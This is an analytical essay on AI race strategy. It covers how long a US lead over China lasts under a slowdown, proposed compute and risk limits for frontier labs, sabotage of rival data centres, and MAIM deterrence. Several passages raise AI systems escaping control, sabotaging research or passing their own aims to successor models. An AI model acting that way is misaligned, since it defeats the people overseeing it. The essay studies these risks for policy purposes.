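A front-runner that leaves the race delays frontier progress by about as long as its lead, which is no more than it could achieve by pausing. Another company is then in front, and the one that left has no say in how the new leader proceeds. The case for leaving therefore depends on whether the departure would persuade a government or other companies to act.

### How large the leads are

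Outsiders can compare only the models that companies have released. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single capability index and counts the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. In an analysis from the start of 2026, it found that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026, puts the present lead at about four to eight months. This estimate is the team's judgement, not a new measurement, but it is close to Epoch's average.

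Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also trail closed ones by a few months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier systems, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at about three months. The gap indicates how long the leading companies can keep a capability behind their own safeguards before a similar one is freely available.

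Either kind of gap could differ from the real one. A company may use a system internally for months before releasing it, so the leader could be further ahead than its products suggest, or a rival could be hiding a system of its own. A follower can also train its models to do well on the tests, and so match the leader's scores while being less able to do research.

Plan C depends on a different lead, the one a company will have over its nearest competitor when it automates its research. Nobody can measure that yet. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40 percent of them employees of frontier AI companies, to guess it by a show of hands. The typical answer was about three months. He also asked how much of the lead the company would give up for safety, and the typical answer was a third, or about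 one month. That is close to the five weeks implied by Lifland's figures. This is weak evidence, but many of these people work at the companies that would have to make the choice. Greenblatt allowed for a lead of two to nine months. In *AI 2040* the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic than either, and expects the winner of the race to have little lead and not to slow down on its own.

The United States has a much larger advantage in hardware than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. Nobody can convert this ratio directly into months of lead, but it affects how fast China could progress without American help and whether China could stay ahead after catching up.

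### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rival's pace. The rival gains 1 − f months of progress on it every month, and so catches up after

L / (1 − f) months.

With a lead of six months, a full stop can last six months. At half speed the leader stays in front for 12 months, which sounds like a better bargain. But in those 12 months it makes six months of progress, which would have taken six months at full speed. It has delayed its own progress by six months, exactly as it would have done by stopping. The result is the same for any f, since

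L / (1 − f) − fL / (1 − f) = L.

A leader therefore has the same amount of extra time however gently it slows down, and it can only choose which part of its development gets that time.

When a leading laboratory has several rivals, its lead over the nearest one limits how long it can pause. A laboratory two months ahead of an American competitor and six months ahead of China can stop for two months by itself. If regulation stops the competitor too, both can stop for six months.

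The formula assumes that the follower keeps a steady pace and builds only on its own work. The follower may catch up faster by distilling the leader's models or stealing its algorithms. If copying made it a quarter faster, a six-month lead would last 4.8 months after the leader stopped completely. If it stole half the lead at once, only three months would remain. But if part of its ordinary progress comes from the leader's work, it will slow down when the leader does. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last in each case.

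| The follower | Leader stops | Leader moves at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own pace | 6 months | 12 months |
| Copies more than before and moves a quarter faster | 4.8 months | 8 months |
| Steals three months' worth of progress at the start | 3 months | 6 months |
| Owes half its progress to the leader and slows with it | 12 months | 24 months |

Anyone who stole the weights of the leader's best system would catch up at once, however long the lead. This is a particular danger for Plan C, because the laboratory would have a very powerful system while it worked on safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a good chance that such a system would leak or be stolen, as thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He says the same of the techniques used to build it. He would pause progress on frontier algorithms until both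 security and alignment are ready. The AI Futures Project also considers American companies far from able to keep out a large state's intelligence services. A laboratory with poor security might therefore be able to use almost none of a six-month lead to slow down.

### Whether followers slow down too

The main objection to using a lead to slow down is that a less careful rival would take the lead. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which Chinese companies have reached the frontier and even overtaken the United States, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models make large-scale repression possible. But in this scenario China catches up because American policymakers failed to close the loopholes that give it access to American compute, not because anyone slowed down for safety. The scenario is therefore an argument for tighter export controls, which someone who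 favours Plan C+ could also support because they would lengthen the lead. It counts against a slowdown only if the slowdown would last longer than the lead.

Kokotajlo again replies that followers would slow down too, since they rely on leaks and distillation. He told 80,000 Hours that they also copy what is public. Everyone could see that Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents was paying off, so others invested in them too. As for leaks, he assumes that Chinese intelligence services have penetrated all the American AI companies.

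His team at the AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months. For this dependence to explain the delay, it would have to slow China to roughly between a third and two thirds of its current pace. If the estimate is right, a country can hold back for about twice as long as its measured lead suggests.

The estimate is uncertain, and it rests on followers' dependence on the leader, which may not be constant. If the leader stops but customers can still use its latest model, followers can go on distilling from it and may close much of the gap at their old pace. They would slow down mostly after that, when they had to find new ideas themselves instead of taking the leader's. The leader could slow them sooner by keeping its best model off the market, but it would lose revenue. The part about espionage is also an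 assumption, as Kokotajlo admits that little is publicly known about it.

The reply works less well for Plan C than for Plan C+. An American competitor also copies good ideas, but it has its own frontier researchers and large data centres, so it would probably slow down less if the leader paused. The leader's nearest rival is therefore likely to depend on it relatively little. Under Plan C+, regulation means the leader no longer has to worry about that rival. The remaining competitor is a Chinese follower, which depends more heavily on American work and has less compute.

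The objection also treats a slowdown as permanent. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. Someone would have to notice in time, and a government that had misjudged a secret Chinese project could be too late. Still, reversing a slowdown is easier than recovering from an AI system that has escaped control. In *America First*, mtslive questions whether China is about to overtake the United States at all, arguing that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If so, the United States could slow its own development without first coordinating with China.

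### When to slow down

A laboratory can delay for only a limited time in total, so it matters when it does so. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops for four months in 2027, two years before it can automate its research, while its rivals carry on as before. It would have used most of its lead to study systems that will soon be obsolete, and would have two months left for the period when its systems become most dangerous.

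A month of waiting should also allow more safety research later, because AI systems could do much of the work. If safety research sped up as much as software research does in the Plan D timeline, a month would allow five months of work at today's speed once AI had automated coding, and 25 months of work a few months after that. This assumes that people could trust the AI systems' work, which would be hardest to check when the laboratory relied on it most.

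Waiting also makes sense only if the laboratory would recognise the right moment to slow down. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing would be good by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. But AI would take over programming gradually, and people inside a company might argue for months about whether they had reached that point. By the time they agreed, their systems might already have passed a more dangerous point. A government that had planned to act at that stage could also change its mind.

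The lead may also be gone by then. A competitor could find a better method or copy the leader's, and a company that had saved its whole lead for the critical period would have none left to use for slowing down. Racing until the last moment leaves more for spies to steal. If the United States slowed down now while improving its security as fast as it could, it might have a larger lead over China at superhuman levels of capability than if it had raced there with poor security. The benefit depends on how quickly companies can improve their security. If that takes many years, slowing early would mostly use up the lead.

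Starting early also has political advantages, because a government that has already applied moderate limits will have trained inspectors and a precedent for stricter limits. Some members of the AI Futures Project think slowing aggressively now would clearly be good, and others consider it neutral or only slightly good. All of them favour a trial of moderate limits, which would use little of the lead and test whether the rules work. That seems a sensible compromise, because the strongest reason to act early is to gain experience, which a trial would provide, and the strongest reasons for saving the lead apply to large slowdowns.

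### How a government could pace the frontier

*How to pace the US frontier* proposes four measures that would turn Plan C+ into rules, and calls them tentative. The team wrote it in about a week, after more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on pacing AI. The paper also says that in practice it may be good to regulate at home before seeking an international agreement, whereas in *AI 2040* the agreement comes first.

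The simplest measure is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to devote all their compute to running existing models for customers. This would stop them from training new frontier models, but they could still produce data for later training and find cheaper ways to run the models they had. The team regards a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

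Another measure lets training continue but limits how much compute it can use. For example, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check these shares. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, because otherwise they could disguise training as serving customers.

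Safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable, since much work does both. The team would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with their safety compute. A company would then gain little by using that compute for a commercial advance, because it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's production systems, which most need study, for fear of revealing how those systems work. For this reason, the team would start with a requirement of about 5 percent, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise the share if the arrangement produced useful safety work.

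Kokotajlo suggested a milder version to 80,000 Hours, in which 80 percent of compute would go to serving customers and 20 percent to research and training. Companies now use perhaps half of their compute for research and training. He guessed that the change would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. If the United States had a six-month lead over a follower that kept its own pace, it would stay ahead for 24 months with a 25 percent slowdown and 12 months with a 50 percent slowdown. Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Kokotajlo recommended a stricter limit to a Senate subcommittee, with about 10 percent of compute for AI research.

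If followers learn by distillation, rules that push compute towards customers would help them, because wider use of the leading models would produce more answers to copy. Such rules should therefore come with measures to detect and block large-scale copying. The extra time would also come mostly at fairly low levels of capability, while the AI Futures Project would prefer most of it late in the intelligence explosion.

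As an alternative to compute shares, the government could limit which AI systems companies may use for research. The team suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with compute shares, this rule would allow faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. It would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or give its successor its own aims. The public would probably also get new models before companies used them to build the next ones. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress very little. However, auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research, and a company that wanted to evade the rule would have a reason to make that unclear.

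The team prefers to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below a limit such as 1 percent a month. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design. If the company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, the company could withdraw that model, whereas a general slowdown would leave it in use.

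To illustrate the limit, the team imagines three companies and a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed. It assumes that the rule would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent, and arrives at a limit of roughly 1 percent a month for each company. Over 18 months, three companies each running that risk would reach a total of about 42 percent, close to the assumed figure. But the rule is meant to make takeoff longer. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total of almost 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6 percent a month. A monthly limit therefore guarantees little safety unless the government also decides how long the dangerous period may last.

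Nobody has yet shown that assessors could estimate such risks accurately, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, because bias in a risk estimate is hard to prove. Limits on compute are cruder, but they apply equally to every company, and an inspector who ignored a violation would be easier to catch.

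## Sabotaging a rival to gain time

A country that slows down alone must speed up again when a rival comes close. Sabotaging the rival could postpone that moment. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and China refuses any deal the United States could verify. Six months may be too short to make a dangerous system safe. If the United States set the Chinese programme back by 18 months, American developers could stop for two years before China caught up.

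Ongoing interference could have a similar effect, which is the reasoning behind Plan B. If it halved China's pace, a six-month lead would last 12 months after American developers stopped. If it cut that pace to a quarter, the lead would last 24 months.

The plan fails if the attack delays the rival only briefly, if retaliation does more harm than the delay does good, or if the attacker keeps racing with a longer lead.

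### Plan B in *AI 2040*

The supplement to *AI 2040* distinguishes two versions of sabotage. One uses only cyberattacks and interference with supply chains, while the other also uses physical force. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates of how long takeoff would last as about two years under the cyber version and three under the physical one. Under Plan C+, domestic regulation and measures such as export controls would stretch takeoff to a year and a half. By these figures, a campaign of cyberattacks against a nuclear power gains about six months more than Plan C+, and physical attacks gain about 18. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, and the six-month gain could easily be smaller than his margin of error.

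In the accompanying story, the American president announces a coalition. Countries that join and follow its rules will get access to frontier AI, and the others "will become our adversaries". The president also merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the main American laboratories into one project under presidential control, which brings the dangers of any such merger. Other governments ask how they can check that the United States is keeping to the rules, but get no satisfying answer because it will not consider letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. The rivalry moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

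Each country in this story escalates because it fears the other will get there first, so neither is the villain. In the usual case for sabotage, the rival refuses a verifiable deal, but here the United States refuses the inspections that a deal would need. A government in that position could still offer inspections before it attacked anyone, and if China accepted, the main reason for Plan B would be gone.

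The team has "complicated feelings" about Plan B. If executed well, it might achieve a longer slowdown than Plan C. But the team thinks the risk of war is high, and considers even a well-executed Plan B significantly worse than a negotiated slowdown or an indefinite halt.

### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

No state is publicly known to have set back another's frontier AI programme. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to delay nuclear weapons, which were also meant to gain time.

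Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to computers far outside the plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed it had delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage was inconclusive, that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period of the attack, and that the worm may even have helped Iran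 by exposing weaknesses it could then correct.

Iran replaced the broken machines and expanded the plant. It also invested in cyberattacks of its own. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The Justice Department later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks. Iran might have done some of this without Stuxnet, but Stuxnet gave it a motive and an example.

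Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 was a clearer physical success. It destroyed the French-built reactor before it had started operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. If the reactor would otherwise have produced the material for a weapon by the mid-1980s, as the Israeli government feared, the strike gained at least five years.

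The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes the assumption behind that calculation in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources and interviews with Iraqi scientists. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear capability before the attack but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. The strike persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a covert weapons programme with far more money and staff. This programme had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than using the reactor would have been, and its managers wasted much of their effort. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

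Her finding allows for some delay, since a determined Iraq might have moved faster with the reactor than without it. But the strike made Iraq more determined, which the attackers had left out of their estimate of the time gained. Not all targets respond this way. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, although it had relied on North Korean help to build it and was soon fighting a civil war.

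The delay is hardest to measure in the most recent case. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon then estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Part of the disagreement was over whether Iran had moved about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the strikes.

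Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and at an American base in Qatar near its end. It then suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors, so outsiders knew less about the programme after the strikes than before. The United States and Israel did not think the first strikes had settled the matter, and at the end of February 2026 they began a second, larger campaign. Iran retaliated against several Gulf states as well as Israel.

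For Plan B, the dispute over the figures may be as important as the delay itself. A state that plans to use the gained time for safety has to decide in advance how long it can stop, whereas one that has bombed a weapons plant can wait and see how quickly the target recovers. If American leaders believed they had gained two years but had gained only four months, they would still be holding back when China overtook them. A cautious government would therefore plan on the lowest estimate and give up much of the slowdown that the attack was supposed to make possible.

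### Where the comparison with AI fails

An attack on a data centre would leave most of a rival's AI knowledge intact. Unlike a destroyed centrifuge, a trained model can be restored from a copy, because its weights and the code that produced it are files that a developer can store in several places. The developer's researchers also remember which methods worked. And China could keep absorbing American discoveries through leaks while it replaced its machines.

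Replacement might be quick. Epoch AI, whose work 80,000 Hours cites, estimates that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If one country's capacity grew at that rate, the chips it installed over the next seven months would equal all those it already had. Suppose that an attack destroyed a share x of its compute but left deliveries of new chips untouched. The country would be back at its old capacity after

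7 × log₂(1 + x) months,

which can never exceed seven months. The table also shows how far its hardware would still be behind schedule 14 months after the attack.

| Share of compute destroyed | Time to regain the old capacity | Hardware delay remaining after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 90% | 6.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 2.9 months |

The remaining delay is small because, without an attack, capacity would have quadrupled in 14 months. After losing 90 percent of its original capacity, the country would have 3.1 times that capacity by then instead of 4 times. The calculation leaves out the experiments the country missed, and it assumes that buildings and power are ready for the new chips. Export controls may also hold Chinese growth below the global rate. If China's capacity doubled only once a year, losing every chip could set it back by as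 much as a year. Still, a single strike is unlikely to gain the two years that Plan B is meant to provide. For that, the attacker would have to keep attacking or cut off the supply of new chips, and either would turn a covert operation into a long conflict.

Data centres are easier to find than most weapons laboratories. About 99 percent of AI compute sits in large facilities, according to 80,000 Hours, so a first attack would have many targets. The owner would then have good reason to spread its machines over smaller, buried or hidden sites. This would gain the attacker some more time, because training slows when machines have to exchange data over longer distances. But the negotiated slowdown relies on inspectors being able to find nearly all the chips. If sabotage led the owner to hide them, a later agreement could be impossible to verify. The strikes on Iran similarly reduced what inspectors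 could see.

Commercial data centres that train frontier models may also run services for hospitals, banks, factories and millions of ordinary users, so damage would reach people who have nothing to do with a race to superintelligence. In March 2026, during the second campaign against Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged another in Bahrain. Customers' services failed as a result. An attack on Chinese cloud companies could cause much larger outages, and the Chinese government would find it hard to treat it as a limited move against AI research.

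The United States is vulnerable to the same methods. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which could be compromised for surveillance or sabotage. Moving these supply chains home would take years. Chips are largely fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. Iraq and Iran had no comparable leverage over the countries that attacked them.

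Retaliation would be especially damaging to a country that had slowed down for safety. It would keep its lead if it lost some data centres, since it would still have its models and algorithms. But it needs those data centres for safety research, and without them the time it had gained would be much less useful.

Sabotage suits AI better than nuclear weapons mainly because a short delay can be enough. To prevent a state from obtaining a nuclear weapon, an attacker must keep succeeding for decades. Plan B needs a delay of only a year or two. A setback as long as the one Obama's officials claimed for Stuxnet would turn a six-month lead into one of two years or more. But the delay must come when AI is about to automate its own development, and governments may not recognise that moment in time.

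### Retaliation and escalation

Past attacks on weapons programmes did not always lead to a wider war. Iraq could do little to retaliate for the bombing of its Osirak reactor because it was already fighting Iran. Iran answered Stuxnet with cyberattacks, and in June 2025 it gave warning before firing on the American base in Qatar, which helped both sides stop. These precedents suggest that a target may choose a limited response when it is weaker than its attacker and expects to survive the attack.

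Neither condition would clearly hold for China. It has at least 600 nuclear warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 estimate, and the world's largest manufacturing sector. It might also see sabotage as the start of an attempt to dominate it permanently. In *AI 2040*, the Chinese government worries about what the United States would do to China if it reached superintelligence first. An American attack would seem to confirm that fear, and a government that expected to be helpless in two years could decide to fight now.

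The closest precedent involving China ended in restraint. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson show in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later, and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war. The case suggests that officials have sometimes overestimated how urgently they needed to act. It doesn't prove that restraint would work with AI, because a few Chinese bombs could not have disarmed the United States, whereas a superintelligence might.

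Covert attacks seem safer because the attacker can deny them, and the victim can play down the damage if it doesn't want to respond. But secrecy could also lead a government to retaliate against an attack that never happened. Training runs fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival for an accident. If it found a foreign intruder in its computers, it might be unable to tell whether the intruder wanted to steal a model, slow down training or prepare for war, and it might assume the worst.

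Physical attacks remove most of this ambiguity but make it harder to back down. A strike on Chinese territory would be publicly visible and kill Chinese citizens, so leaders who ignored it would look weak. Lifland estimates that the physical version of Plan B would gain more time, but it is also the version most likely to lead to war, in which case those estimates would no longer apply.

### Sabotage without a slowdown

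Even if sabotage worked, the extra time would help safety only if the attacker then slowed down. *AI 2040* warns that leaders might adopt the first half of Plan B, the sabotage, and drop the second, the slowdown. According to Hamamoto, it argues that this would combine all the disadvantages of Plan D with greater concentration of power and earlier escalation between the countries.

The United States could sabotage China's AI development and then not slow down its own. Sabotage would appeal to people who want to beat China, including many who don't believe that AI could escape control, while a slowdown would appeal mainly to people who do believe it. Once the attack had succeeded, those who wanted to beat China would have what they wanted, and they could argue that the United States should use its advantage before China recovered. Companies would want to sell better models, and the armed forces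 would want better systems in case China retaliated. The AI Futures Project already doubts that the winner of a race would slow down on its own, and hostility after an attack would give the winner another reason not to.

In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, increased enmity can cancel the safety gained from sabotage. If sabotage doubled the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity on both sides from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4, despite the risk of war it had taken.

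A government could make the slowdown more credible by regulating its own companies first, as in Plan C+, and considering sabotage only if China were about to catch up. Safety work would then begin before any sabotage, and the public could see whether the government was serious. If a government is unwilling to use its existing lead for safety, there is little reason to expect it to use a longer one that way. Sabotage might also prove unnecessary, because China would slow down too if it relies on American progress as heavily as Kokotajlo thinks.

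### If conflict may come anyway

Supporters of Plan B can concede that it is dangerous but argue that the other plans are dangerous too. *AI 2040* predicts that under Plan D, China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would eventually realise that an American intelligence explosion is coming and fear domination. Any of the nuclear powers among them might attack at that point, when the stakes would be higher and AI weapons more capable. A limited cyber campaign in 2029 could be less destructive than a war in 2031. The scenario also notes that militaries would prepare offensive options under any plan, even the negotiated slowdown.

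This reply is strongest against people who think racing is the peaceful choice. If war is likely once one country pulls far ahead, an early attack that stops any country from doing so could save lives. But Plan B is meant to keep the United States ahead, so it would not remove the fear that makes other countries want to attack. It might weaken China for a time, but Russia would still have just as much reason to worry about American superintelligence.

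The reply also treats preparing for an attack as though it were nearly the same as attacking. Under the negotiated slowdown, each side has consented to the threat against its new data centres abroad, whereas Plan B would involve attacking machines inside China without its consent. A state can keep weapons ready for years without using them, and negotiations that fail in 2029 could succeed in 2030 if neither side has attacked in the meantime.

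## Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

A state that can sabotage its rival may get what it wants without doing so. If American leaders knew that China could wreck any superintelligence project before it was finished, they might never start one, and China might hold back for the same reason. Unlike Plan B, which depends on carrying out an attack, deterrence has failed if an attack takes place.

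### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes such a standoff and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

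They reason that a state that expects to lose the race has an incentive to disable its rival's project while it still can, because its own survival is at risk whether or not the winner keeps control of the superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that promises would not change this. Russia, for example, would not trust American assurances of peaceful use.

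The main target of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is "intelligence recursion", its term for fully automated AI research. A state that suspected a rival of this would start with espionage and could then secretly corrupt training runs. If that failed, it could attack openly over computer networks, cut off chip supplies, or bomb data centres and their power plants. Beyond that, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with small attacks gives the rival several chances to back down.

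To keep the standoff stable, states would announce these steps in advance, discuss which projects alarm them, and let each other inspect their data centres. They would also avoid burying or fortifying those data centres, because a state whose project was safe from attack would have no reason to hold back.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly helpful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model of the race from 2025, shows why. Suppose that a nuclear first strike costs I and disarms the enemy with probability π. Success is worth V, and failure brings retaliation that does damage D. The strike is worthwhile only if

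V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D = 100 and I = 1, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize worth about 12, while one with a 10 percent chance needs a prize worth 910. Each side can therefore wait when both can retaliate reliably. The model assumes that the loser of the AI race cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates every field, and that the loser also suffers if the winner's AI escapes control. A state that fears losing therefore has to act before the race is decided.

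In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, objects to this reversal. He argues that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from Cold War deterrence. They want it to hold only for some years, until states can move to a standoff they can verify.

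### Who might attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could tempt a state into a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The newsletter Import AI quotes RAND's finding that such an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last.

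Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette's work at the low end. They also point out that a frightened government would have to believe three things: that AI can give a country lasting dominance, that the United States is about to get such an AI, and that it would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones were true, they would see a 12.5 percent chance of such a threat. At 90 percent each, they would see a 73 percent chance. Moderate doubts about each step therefore greatly reduce the motive for war.

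Fear can also spread without any decision by the American government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had beaten the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. Beijing could see a race between private companies as an American national project.

China might still hope to catch up, but a country with a weak AI industry may have less reason to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models. Deterring a race between the United States and China would not necessarily reassure Russia.

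### Whether the standoff already exists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that the world was already approaching a standoff like MAD. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt claimed only that the world "may soon enter" one. They also recommended building on this standoff, and critics have had trouble separating the recommendation from the prediction. A defender of the paper, commenting on an essay by two of those critics, admitted that the paper could have been clearer. On the commenter's reading, the prediction is that states can already watch and cripple each other's AI projects and will have reason to do so, and the recommendation is to keep the projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

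The evidence that states could sabotage a rival's AI projects is stronger than the evidence that they intend to. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by Barnett and Scher's institute, MIRI, David Abecassis asked why nobody had yet gone beyond export controls to stop a rival's progress. Mazarr finds that neither government seems to think in MAIM's terms, and that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes human-level general AI as a rising priority in Beijing but not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley.

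American thinking may be changing. CNAS urges policymakers to rehearse when and how they would block a Chinese attempt to build such AI, and its analyst Jacob Stokes has raised the possibility of preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A rival could take this slogan as evidence of a military doctrine, even though it isn't one.

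If the prediction is right, a government that refuses to plan for MAIM will still face threats of sabotage, but without agreed rules. If the prediction is wrong, a government that announces it will attack advanced AI projects could create the hostility it fears.

### What a threat needs in order to work

Threatening sabotage can deter a race only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, agree on what would trigger sabotage, and disable the project in time. Each must also believe that the other would carry out the threat.

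Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the biggest data centre campuses to become high-value military targets. Large data centres are easy to see, but a satellite image doesn't show whether the machines inside are serving customers or designing the next AI. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Spies might learn more, though they have missed very large programmes before. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then ran a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true size only from defectors. Training spread over many smaller sites would be even harder to find.

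Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a state should threaten an attack when it can't tell whether the other side has done anything wrong.

Barnett and Scher add that, for the threat to work, security at AI companies must be good enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Hendrycks and Khoja consider most companies' security remarkably lax, so rival states can get in now, but terrorists and criminals may be able to as well. Inspections could let companies improve their security without hiding their work from other governments.

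The second condition is an agreed line that AI development must not cross. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI takes over research gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that China could say which step went too far. Abecassis adds that improving a model's general ability usually improves its research ability too, even if nobody intends it. A line drawn at full automation of research also leaves very little time to respond. He would draw it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But countries would then also lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

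Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive such an attack would have to be. However, a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas a company could automate its research without any visible event. Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue against MAIM. If the threat of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking the American grid, it could also deter attacks on American data centres.

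A rival may also have too little time to act. Abecassis thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja point to projections of months to years. In the Plan D timeline, superintelligence arrives about half a year after research reaches 25 times today's speed. If a rival's spies took three months to notice that speedup, the project would already have made more than six years of progress at today's rate, even without speeding up further.

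A rival that noticed in time would still have to stop the work. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's big data centres are hard to put underground, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. An attacker might need to hit only the few sites doing the dangerous research, but it would have to know which ones. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' programmes without halting either, though he grants that these games are a limited sample.

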